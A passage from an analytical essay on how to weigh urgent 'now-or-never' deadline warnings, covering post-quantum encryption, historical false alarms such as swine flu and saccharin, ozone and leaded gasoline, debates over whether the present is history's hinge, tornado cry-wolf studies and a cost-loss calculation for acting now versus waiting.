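The reason for switching before the computer exists is that spies can copy encrypted data today and read it later, which the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) calls "harvest now, decrypt later". The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple rule. Data are at risk if

years the data must stay secret + years the switch takes > years until the computer arrives

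Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 25 years, needs five years to switch, and will face a quantum computer in 15 years. A record it sends with the old encryption just before it finishes switching must stay secret until year 30, but a thief can read it from year 15. To be safe, the hospital would have had to finish switching ten years ago. It should still switch now, since each month of delay exposes another month of records.

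This is literally a now-or-never claim, because once someone has copied a message, its owner can't strengthen the encryption on that copy. Digital signatures are less urgent because a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery. That is probably why the order allows an extra year for signatures.

The calls for a faster switch in December 2026 had another cause. On 2 December the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, backed the government's advice in OpenAI's *Joint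 statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

The public can't check the discoveries. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the government won't name the affected methods and that, as he understands it, those who know are sworn to secrecy. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier tried to identify the methods from the NSA's list of what to look for, which points to some widely used systems based on elliptic curves. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) adds that a reliable source told him one of these systems was "broken". Cryptographers use that word for a method weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet read real messages. Schneier thinks the panic is unwarranted but the problem is real.

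There are also some doubts about the replacements. Two days before the announcement, Anthropic published research that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The research doesn't provide a practical attack, but the company is now somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards (NIST, 2026). Schneier was surprised that the NSA would hurry people toward newer methods that cryptographers have studied less. One sensible answer is to use an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA's guidance now allows this, despite the agency's earlier advice.

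Some of those calling for speed stand to benefit from it. Otto quotes the security chief of Keyfactor, which sells products for managing encryption, calling the announcement "yet another wake-up call". Many cryptographers also distrust the NSA. The eight companies' support is better evidence, because they will have to do much of the work. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports similar advice from independent experts, who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but that businesses should still move quickly.

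It is too early to say whether the deadlines are right. But organizations that switched early out of fear of quantum computers have already gained some protection against a threat they didn't foresee.

### Where the dates came from

Forecasters could be wrong only about the damage from Y2K, because the software fault set the date. January 2000 was quiet, but it followed years of repairs, so it doesn't settle how much damage the fault would have done without them. The systems that nobody repaired are better evidence of that.

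Nuclear war is a risk every year, with no fixed date. When Snow's ten years passed without one, a listener should have lowered their estimate of that risk somewhat, but had no reason to think 1971 much safer than 1969. Action after the deadline also still worked, and governments have cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

Joy was guessing when someone would invent something, as many people have done with AI. When such a date passes without the invention, we learn that the guess was too early, but not much about how dangerous the invention would be. These guesses can also be too late. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

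The net neutrality campaigners were predicting what companies would choose to do. No technical fault or physical process determined the outcome, and companies could change their plans when states passed new laws. The best available guide was therefore how the companies had behaved before the rules took effect.

The encryption deadlines also depend on when someone will build a quantum computer that can break current encryption, but planners don't need to know the year, because they know roughly how long their secrets must last and how long the switch will take. If a secret must last 30 years, a quantum computer 25 years away is close enough to justify switching now.

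## How much should failed deadlines count against a new one?

Skeptics often answer a new deadline with a list of old ones that failed, such as Ehrlich's famines or the ice-free Arctic summer that Wadhams expected by 2016. Such a list can mislead even if every item is accurate, because people who collect failed predictions leave out the warnings that came true and the disasters that people averted. If experts issue 100 warnings and 60 are sound, an author can fill a book with the other 40, and a reader who knows only that book will expect the next warning to be false.

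### Counting false alarms

One of several such books is the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which covers fears about the products of technology, from artificial sweeteners to cell phones. The council argued that campaigners exaggerated very small risks in some cases, and in others knew or should have known that there was no risk.

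Hansen and Tickner checked whether cases like these really were false alarms. Their review, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, is a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They searched the literature and interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. Most came from a handful of books, largely by skeptics.

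A case counted as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. A government had to have acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk didn't exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, asbestos in schools, secondhand smoke and lung cancer |
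| Still undecided | 32 | Cell phones, genetically modified crops |
| No government acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites, which may help cause cancer but prevent botulism in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, corn blight, saccharin, food irradiation |

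In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu that never returned. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture planned for extra corn because it expected a blight to destroy much of the crop, but the blight did far less damage than in 1970. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a mechanism that doesn't matter in people. American regulators held back approval of irradiated food, which expert reviews have repeatedly found safe to eat.

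Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their figures don't support so strong a claim. They counted four false alarms in 88 cases, or 4.5%. However, 32 of the cases are undecided, and some of those will presumably turn out to be false alarms. Among the 32 other cases that they classed as either real or false, the rate is 12.5%.

The first condition also makes the number smaller. It makes sense for measuring how often governments overreact, which is what Hansen and Tickner wanted to know, but someone deciding whether to believe a warning doesn't care whether a government acted on it. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism began with a study of 12 children, and large studies later found no link. That was plainly a false alarm in the ordinary sense. Counting all 11 unregulated cases as false would give 15 out of 43, or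 35%, which is too high because one of the 11 is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

The verdicts themselves are open to dispute. Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) criticized the journal article in which Hansen, Tickner and a colleague first published the review, arguing that they had labeled risks "real" without evidence of actual harm. For example, they had treated deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, or a statistical association as proof of a cause. Some entries on the list support this criticism. Hansen and Tickner put the flavoring monosodium glutamate among the real risks, though food regulators generally consider it safe. They accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

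They also had a side in the argument. Tickner co-wrote *The Precautionary Principle in Action*, a handbook for the Science and Environmental Health Network, which promotes early action against uncertain risks. That is a reason to look closely at the verdicts, where there was most room for judgment. But the selection of cases favored the skeptics, who had picked most of them. Their examples of false alarms included global warming and the link between secondhand smoke and lung cancer. The review is good evidence that lists of false alarms are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that false alarms are rare.

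The agency's first volume, published in 2001, had the opposite bias. All its case studies were missed warnings, so someone who read only that volume would conclude that people never worry too much. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none that they considered suitable.

A fairer count would start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. The sociologist Allan Mazur came close, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. He took 31 public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971 from another researcher's 1977 book and judged them with a further generation of evidence. Eighteen of the warnings were valid and 13 (42%) were false alarms.

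Mazur found no relation between how much a warning was hyped and whether it was valid. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were valid more often than those from a government agent or a campaign group. Warnings were valid less often when the news was already full of other health scares.

These are counts of warnings, only some of which had a deadline. The swine flu warning had one because officials wanted to vaccinate people before the next flu season, and the corn blight warning had one because farmers had to plant in spring. These were two of the four agreed false alarms. That may not be a coincidence, because a deadline leaves less time to find out that the danger isn't real, but two cases are too few to establish this.

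The base rate also depends heavily on the reference class. Of the 31 health warnings Mazur studied, 18 were valid. Rode and Fischbeck collected 48 predictions of climate apocalypse whose dates had passed, and none had come true. Someone who hears a new warning has to decide which group it resembles more.

### A heeded warning and a missed one

Damage to the ozone layer is on the list of 88 because a book from 1994 dismissed it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1975 the World Meteorological Organization issued its first global statement on the danger. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone over Antarctica each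 spring, and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to phase the chemicals out.

Every country eventually ratified the treaty. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since declined by about a third relative to levels before the hole appeared. If governments keep to their policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The hole in 2024 was smaller than in recent years, but WMO (2025) attributed this partly to natural variation, so the long-term trend matters more than any one year.

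Governments acted to protect the ozone layer 13 years after the first scientific warning, when the damage was already visible, and it still worked. Anyone who had said in 1975 that it was now or never would have been right about the danger but would have underestimated how long governments had to act. The delay did matter, because the chemicals stay in the air for decades and the Antarctic ozone hole will last about another forty years.

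Governments ignored the warning about leaded gasoline for about half a century. Oil companies began adding lead to gasoline in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. In October 1924, workers at a New Jersey plant that made the additive began to hallucinate, and five died. The next year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning would spread so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research, which was then left mostly to the industry.

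Henderson was right about the harm and the difficulty of reversing it. The United States didn't begin removing lead from gasoline until the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021. Late action worked here too. The average lead level in American children's blood has fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s. But that action came too late for the children who had already grown up breathing lead, and for them Henderson's deadline was real.

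Some harms take decades to show up, so the absence of an obvious disaster shortly after a warning may mean very little. In 1930, warnings about leaded gasoline could have been mistaken for a false alarm, because drivers had been buying it for several years without an obvious disaster.

### When people prevent the disaster

Self-defeating forecasts make the record of past warnings hard to judge, because the predicted disaster can fail to happen both after a false alarm and after a warning that people heeded.

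Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a warning is sound. A sound warning means the disaster has an 80% chance of happening by the forecast date if nobody acts, and a 10% chance if people do. If the warning isn't sound, the disaster won't happen either way. If nobody acts and the date passes without a disaster, the listener should lower the 50% to about 17%. If people did act, the estimate should drop only to about 47%, because the disaster was unlikely even if the warning was sound.

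When people heed a warning and no disaster follows, that should lower our confidence in the forecaster only slightly, and raising it would take other evidence. We would see the same outcome if people had heeded a false alarm, so it doesn't prove that the warning was right, though advocates sometimes treat it as proof.

A skeptic can check the excuse that a warning prevented the disaster it predicted, starting with the wording of the original forecast. The excuse works only if the forecast left room for action to succeed. Ehrlich's didn't, since he had written that no crash program could prevent the famines.

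Then the skeptic can ask whether people did what the forecaster wanted, early enough and on a large enough scale to matter. If they did, the steps between the action and the result should be observable. For ozone, scientists can measure the decline of the chemicals in the stratosphere, and the ozone has started to recover as expected from the chemistry. If the ozone had recovered while the chemicals kept increasing, the treaty would deserve no credit.

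It also helps to compare places that acted with places that didn't. Countries that spent little on the year 2000 bug, for example, also had little trouble. Nobody can make that comparison for ozone, because all countries share one atmosphere, so researchers have used computer models instead. In 2009, a group led by NASA scientists estimated that without the treaty, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. The estimate is useful, but it relies on much of the same science as the original warning, so someone who doubted the warning would have less reason to trust the model than the measurements.

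### What an announcement is worth

Past failures also affect how much weight to give the next announcement. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before anyone announces a deadline, that a particular window is closing. Suppose also that advocates announce a deadline 95% of the time when the window is closing and 70% of the time when it isn't.

In 1,000 such cases, 200 windows are closing, and advocates announce deadlines for 190 of them. They also announce deadlines for 560 of the 800 windows that aren't closing. That makes 750 announcements, of which 190, or about 25%, are correct. Hearing the announcement should therefore raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 25%:

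(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70) = 0.19 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.25

A skeptic who studied these advocates could collect 560 failed deadlines and truthfully report that three out of four announcements were wrong. The next announcement would still be weak evidence of danger.

Silence, on the other hand, would be informative. The advocates stay silent in 250 of the 1,000 cases, and only ten of those windows are closing, so a listener who hears no warning can lower the estimated chance that the window is closing from 20% to 4%.

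Past failures can also lower the listener's initial 20% if they came from the same kind of reasoning as the new claim. Wadhams's missed date counts heavily against another date based on extending the same curve of shrinking ice. It counts much less against a date from a climate model, and hardly at all against a claim about Japanese births. A skeptic who cites an old failure should therefore be able to say what it has in common with the new claim besides having a date.

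The number of people who repeat a deadline matters only if they reached it separately. In the example, one announcement multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36. Ten independent announcements would multiply them by about 21 and raise the estimate from 20% to 84%. If all ten advocates read the same report, though, the other nine add almost nothing. Advocates for one cause mostly read the same reports and attend the same meetings, so a long list of signatures is usually much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

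A listener may also have good reason to act on a chance of 20% or 25%. Under the simple rule for donors, a chance of about 5% that the money will become useless within a year is enough to justify giving it now. The announcement would then make no difference to the decision, because the original 20% was already enough.

### Coffee and drug doses

The blogger Scott Alexander has written about a cruder use of past failures, which he calls the "coffeepocalypse". Somebody had argued online that because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe, AI would be safe too. Alexander had heard the same argument many times with overpopulation or global cooling instead of coffee. He usually replies that people have also worried about things that did happen.

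Alexander then looks for a version of the argument that works. If it is meant only to show that warnings can be wrong, a single case refutes only someone who is completely certain, and few people are. If it is meant to remind the listener of many other panics that came to nothing, the skeptic would have to show that groundless panics are more common than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco or leaded gasoline. He suspects that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible.

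The third possibility is that the coffee story is a small piece of evidence, to be added to others. Alexander thinks this depends on how the skeptic found the story. We would learn a little about how often warnings are right if it were drawn at random from all past warnings, but almost nothing if someone chose it because it was a failure, since everyone already knew that at least one warning had failed.

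Alexander admits that his own side also argues from single cases chosen to suit the argument. He had liked an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who cites Rutherford's mistake about atomic power to warn against dismissing superintelligent AI. But experts have also been right to call many things impossible, including perpetual motion machines. In a footnote, Alexander adds that the coffee story isn't a good example of a false alarm, because kings had feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution and revolutionaries did meet in them.

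Alexander is right about the coffee argument as he describes it, but he is too pessimistic about counting true and false alarms. Mazur did roughly what Alexander asks for, at least for health warnings, and found somewhat more true alarms than false ones, though the count leaves out dangers that nobody warned about. Alexander's criticism also doesn't apply to a skeptic who has looked at all of an advocate's past deadlines, or all the forecasts of one type, and reports how many failed.

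A second essay (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, December 2024) defends people who repeat the same warning. Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and again at 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

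Alexander concludes that such a warning hasn't failed just because nothing happened this time. The doctor said only that 250 mg might kill the patient, and a cautious person has to give the warning before the patient takes the dangerous dose.

But someone who is wrong could reason this way forever. If the drug is harmless at any dose, the doctor will keep warning and the patient will stay fine. Repeated safe steps must be some evidence of safety, or no amount of experience could show that anything is safe.

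A small calculation reconciles the two positions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of ten steps is deadly, and that any of the ten is equally likely to be the deadly one. Each step then starts with a 5% chance of being deadly. After five safe steps, 25 percentage points remain for a deadly step among the last five and 50 for no deadly step. The chance that a deadly step lies ahead has fallen from 50% to 25 ÷ 75, or 33%. The chance that the very next step is deadly has risen from 5% to 5 ÷ 75, or 6.7%.

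| Safe steps so far | Chance that a deadly step lies ahead | Chance that the next step is deadly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 41% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 7 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 9 | 9% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0% | none left |

The patient is right that the drug looks safer overall than it did at the start, but the doctor is also right that the next dose is more dangerous than the first one was. They could agree on every number in the table and still argue, because they are judging different things.

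The result depends on each step being untested, as when the dose keeps increasing. Suppose instead that the patient takes the same dose every time, with a 50% chance that the drug is harmless and a 50% chance that it carries a 10% risk of death per dose. The risk of the first dose is again 5%. After five safe doses, the chance that the drug is dangerous falls to 37%, and the risk of the sixth dose falls to 3.7%. The risk of nuclear war is closer to this second case, at least while the weapons and the governments stay much the same, so a long peace is mildly reassuring about next year as well. Which calculation applies depends on whether people are repeating the same risk or taking a larger one.

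The table's figures also hold only if everyone agreed on ten steps at the beginning. With 1,000 steps, five safe ones would lower the chance of a deadly step only from 50% to 49.9%, and the doctor could reasonably keep warning for a very long time. But a doctor who says "somewhere in the first ten" and then, after ten safe steps, says "somewhere in the next ten" has changed the claim. It is fair to ask people who warn repeatedly how far things would have to go without harm before they changed their minds, because experience can't test their claim if they can't name such a point.

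Alexander's defense also doesn't cover confident forecasts. If the doctor had put the chance of death at 90% for each of the first five doses, the patient's chance of surviving all five would have been one in 100,000 by that estimate, and survival would be strong evidence that the doctor was wrong. Ehrlich made this kind of confident forecast on his opening page. A forecaster who honestly gives a 5% chance each time should expect many quiet outcomes and shouldn't be faulted for them.

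Sometimes we learn more from a safe step than that the patient survived. If the patient survived 500 mg but stopped breathing for a minute, the next dose is much more dangerous than the table suggests. If a blood test found no effect, the next dose is probably less dangerous. We count survivals when we know nothing else about the drug.

### Is our own time likely to be decisive?

Some skeptics think a claim that the present is a decisive moment is improbable whatever the record of the people making it. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, directs this argument at the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others who expect AI to transform the world soon. Copernicus showed that the Earth isn't at the center of the universe, and deBoer wants people to assume that their own era doesn't have a special place in history.

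DeBoer estimates that modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years and supposes that they will last another 50,000. A life of 100 years is about 0.033% of that span, not the 0.33% he gives, so it seems very unlikely that any one person's lifetime includes the most important period in human history. People also tend to think their own time is special because they are living in it. His later essay, *The Rage of the AI Guy*, adds that religious and political movements in many centuries have expected an imminent break in history, and that the believers in each thought they were the ones who had finally got it right.

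The philosopher William MacAskill makes a more careful version of the argument in "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?" He counts one time as more influential than another if someone who wants to improve the long-term future would rather have an extra unit of resources spent directly at that time than at the other. This is close to a donor's choice between giving now and investing to give later. We should spend now if ours is the most influential time, but it may be better to save if a later time is more influential.

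MacAskill's first main argument is about base rates. If humanity survives for another million years, there will be 10,000 more centuries, so without other information, ours has less than a 0.01% chance of being the most influential. Only extraordinary evidence could overcome such a low starting point, and he doubts that we have it. His second argument is that people have learned a great deal over the centuries about how to do good, and if that continues, people in the future will probably be better placed to use resources than we are. He accepts that our time may be unusually influential without being the most influential.

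Toby Ord replied to an early version of this argument on the EA Forum. He mainly objected to spreading the probability of being the hinge evenly over all future centuries. Some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity destroys itself in one century, no later century can be the hinge, so early centuries should get a larger share of the probability than late ones.

The effect can be large. Suppose such an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening in each century. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, then gives the chance that it happens in the next century as 1 ÷ (n + 2), where n is the number of centuries that have passed without it. If humanity survives for a billion years instead of a million, MacAskill's starting probability becomes a thousand times smaller, but Laplace's result doesn't change.

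But the formula's result depends on when the counting starts. Counting the 2,500 centuries since the first modern humans gives a chance of 0.04%, close to deBoer's figure. Counting the 100 or so centuries since farming began gives 1%. Counting only the two full centuries since industrialization began, on the grounds that nobody could have destroyed humanity before then, gives 25%. People who disagree about the prior therefore mostly disagree about which centuries resemble ours, and we can't settle that without looking at what is happening now.

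Andreas Mogensen, another philosopher, published a reply that criticizes both of MacAskill's arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in his definition of an influential time. A person in 1925 who knew what Henderson knew about lead could have done enormous good with a little money, but most people then would have spent it on something else. The definition doesn't specify which of them we should imagine receiving the money, so it leaves open whether 1925 was an influential time.

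In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Alexander first tests deBoer's reasoning against the Soviet satellite false alarm of 1983, perhaps the closest humanity has come to destroying itself in 300,000 years. It happened during deBoer's lifetime, which would be an astonishing coincidence if important events were spread evenly over time.

Alexander then divides events into three types, loosely following an argument by Ord. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over time, so deBoer's calculation works for them. The birth of the greatest playwright depends on how many people are alive, and about 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Inventions and their dangers depend on technical and economic progress. The world economy has roughly tripled since deBoer was born, and Alexander estimates that 15% to 20% of all progress so far, measured proportionally, has happened in that time.

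From this he gets a starting estimate of about 30% that a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution will happen in a person's lifetime now. All past progress has included two such revolutions, so a lifetime that contains 15% of that progress should contain about 0.3 revolutions.

This number is very rough. Two revolutions are a small sample, and the 15 to 20% share depends on the starting date. If a tripling of the economy is 20% of all proportional growth, the total growth must be about 240-fold, which means counting only from around the sixteenth century. Counting from the first farmers would roughly halve the share. Alexander is also unsure how to turn the share into a chance of catastrophe, and offers 7% with a question mark.

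Even so, his objection to deBoer succeeds. deBoer thinks the most valuable technical advances, such as electricity, sanitation and germ theory, came between about 1830 and 1970. Those 140 years are less than 0.05% of the 300,000 he considers. So by his own account a tiny part of history was far more important than the rest, yet someone using his method in 1900 would have concluded that they were almost certainly not living in it.

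Alexander finally argues that evidence can quickly override a starting probability. The chance that a given person is born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but anyone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. The skeptic can accept this and still ask for the evidence. People in many centuries have thought they had such evidence, so it should be something earlier generations lacked, such as nuclear weapons, rather than a general feeling that the world is changing very fast.

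Most now-or-never claims can be true even if our time isn't special. The number of Japanese women of childbearing age will fall in the 2030s whether or not this is the most important century in history. Henderson's window on leaded gasoline was closing in the 1920s, a decade few people would call the hinge of history. There have been thousands of such windows, and a low chance that ours is the decisive century doesn't make a given window less likely to be closing.

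## What does it cost to heed a false deadline or ignore a true one?

People who heed a false deadline spend money and effort that would have done more good elsewhere, and their hurry can make abuses easier to accept, as it probably did with India's sterilization drive. People who ignore a true deadline suffer harm that earlier action would have prevented. A deadline that turns out to be false may also make people less willing to listen to the next warning. Asayama and colleagues expected climate deadlines to have this effect but didn't measure it. Researchers have tried to measure it for tornado warnings, most of which are false.

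### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, in which no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. Heeding the warnings is expensive. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion a year.

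False alarms may also lead to deaths. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 in places where different shares of the warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (a fairly large but ordinary difference), they estimated that a similar tornado would kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more. They had data on casualties but not on whether people ignored warnings.

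Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to observing this. Within a month of a tornado warning, they asked people what they had done in response. The odds that people had protected themselves were about 18% lower for each extra ten percentage points in their county's false alarm rate. Almost two-thirds of people rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, though in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. These ratings didn't predict what people did. The researchers urged significant caution about the result.

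Later surveys didn't find the effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's real rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely both notice the false ones and take action. It wasn't a very strong test, though, because few participants had experience of reliable warnings. On average, 87 or 88% of the warnings in their counties had been false, and about 30% of them lived where every warning in the past five years had been false.

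*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment that varied how many false alarms people saw. Each night, participants received a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt a town's roads, then decided whether to pay for salt or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people were less likely to follow the advice, and trusted it less, when 38 of 56 recommendations were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were. The effect was moderate, and reducing false alarms slightly below the usual rate made no significant difference.

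Very low rates of false alarms also led to worse decisions. If salting a road costs 10 and leaving it icy costs 100, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above 10%. On nights when the chance is only just above 10%, almost nine out of ten recommendations to salt will be false alarms, but all of them will have been good advice. An adviser who hardly ever raises a false alarm is probably staying silent on nights when the town should salt.

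Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made people more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports similar benefits for climate-related decisions. Advocates who leave out the odds because they think the public can't use them are probably mistaken.

Overall, the evidence suggests that the cry-wolf effect exists but is modest and may not appear everywhere. Failures to warn also reduce trust, according to one study reviewed by Lim and colleagues. And people ignore even very accurate warnings for other reasons. LeClerc notes that about two-thirds of residents in some low-lying parts of New York stayed when the city told them to leave before Superstorm Sandy in 2012.

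Campaign deadlines differ from tornado warnings. A single agency issues tornado warnings many times, people learn within hours whether each one was right, and they can protect themselves by going to the basement. Different groups set campaign deadlines years or decades ahead, and people can argue afterward about whether action prevented the harm. The cry-wolf effect could therefore be weaker for campaigns, because most people forget the dates, or stronger, because opponents collect the failed deadlines and remind people of them.

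A failed campaign date can also discredit the danger itself, whereas a false tornado warning doesn't make anyone doubt that tornadoes exist. Toby Ord worries about this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. If the year passes without the event, they may dismiss everyone who was worried, including those who named that year only as one possibility. This is plausible, but no study has followed the same public through several decades of failed deadlines, so nobody knows how large the loss of trust is.

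### What does an alarming message do?

Alarm might be worth some loss of trust if it got people to act. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested the effect of alarm on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Some participants read a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, others received one of ten other interventions, and a control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Participants could also check up to eight tedious pages of numbers, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

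The alarming message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, and did so even among many people who doubted climate change. But it reduced the number of trees people planted. It also reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate (up to about 65 out of 100). Average support did not fall, because most participants believed strongly in climate change.

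The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have planted fewer trees simply because they had less time left for the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five interventions appeared to increase planting, but the alarming message was not among them. The gentler methods had small effects too. The most effective one for policy support, writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future, raised support by 2.6%.

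The experiment can't show what happens when a deadline expires, because its message described consequences without setting a deadline and the researchers measured the effect on the same day. It does show why an advocate could easily overestimate the value of alarm. An advocate can easily count shares but is unlikely to notice that doubters have become a little less willing to support a carbon tax.

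### When is it better to act now?

Someone deciding whether to heed a deadline faces what weather researchers call a cost-loss problem, a choice between a certain cost and a possible larger loss. Suppose that:

- acting now costs C and prevents the loss
- the problem is real with probability p
- if the problem is real, the window shuts before next year with probability q, and the loss is then L
- waiting a year reveals whether the problem is real

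Someone who waits pays nothing if the problem turns out not to be real. If it is real and the window is still open, they pay C a year late. If the window has shut, they lose L. Acting now is better when the average cost of waiting is greater than C:

p[qL + (1 − q)C] > C

Let C be 10, L be 100 and p be 0.2. If q is 0.3, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (30 + 7) = 7.4, which is less than C, so it is better to wait. If q is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.2 × (50 + 5) = 11, which is more than C, so it is better to act. The break-even point is a q of about 0.44. If p rises to 0.5, acting is better once q exceeds about 0.11.

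| Chance that the problem is real (p) | q needed if the loss is 100 | q needed if the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | acting now never wins | 9% |
| 20% | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The condition is easier to understand in another form:

pq(L − C) > (1 − p)C

The left side is the average loss avoided by acting now, before the window shuts, and the right side is the average amount wasted by acting on a problem that isn't real. If q is zero, the left side is zero however large the loss, so it is better to wait for the answer.

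Showing that a problem is serious therefore takes different evidence from showing that the window for acting on it is closing. An advocate who proves that a problem is real and terrible has good evidence about p and L but none about q. If a skeptic replies that earlier deadlines on the same problem passed without the window closing, that is evidence about q, but it doesn't show that the problem is imaginary or mild. The two can argue for a long time without addressing each other's claims, since both may be right.

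L should include only the harm that late action could no longer prevent. The loss from missing the 1.5°C target, for example, is the extra damage from warming that peaks at 1.7 or 1.8°C, not all the damage from climate change. Advocates are tempted to count more, because when L is very large, even a small q is enough to justify acting. Skeptics can make the opposite mistake with C, by counting the full price of a policy and leaving out its other benefits, such as cleaner air.

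In the earlier example, a chance of about 5% that the window would close was enough to justify giving now. The 44% here is higher because waiting can gain much more. The earlier donor was going to give the money to the cause in either year, so waiting gained only a year's interest, whereas here it may reveal that the whole expense is unnecessary.

The same calculation can include lost trust. Suppose the supporters of a public campaign lose another 5 in credibility if the problem turns out not to be real. With p at 0.2, that adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the average cost of acting now, so q must exceed 0.67 instead of 0.44. Advocates can avoid some of this loss by giving odds instead of a confident date.

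The calculation also assumes that a year of waiting settles whether the problem is real. If we learn nothing in that year, we face the same choice next year with the same 20% chance. Acting is worthwhile at those odds, because a 20% chance of losing 100 is worse than a certain loss of 10, so delay only adds the risk that it becomes too late to act. Ord thinks AI is close to this case. He expects the uncertainty about when AI will transform the world to last until it is already happening, when only blunt responses will be left. Skeptics who recommend waiting for better evidence should be able to say what evidence they expect and when.

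People don't naturally reason this way. LeClerc describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Offered a program that would save 200 people for certain, or one with a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain one. A second group chose between the same programs, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain, and under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. A warning usually offers a choice between losses, either from acting or from not acting, and LeClerc suggests that this may be one reason people gamble by ignoring warnings.

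### Which step is harder to undo?

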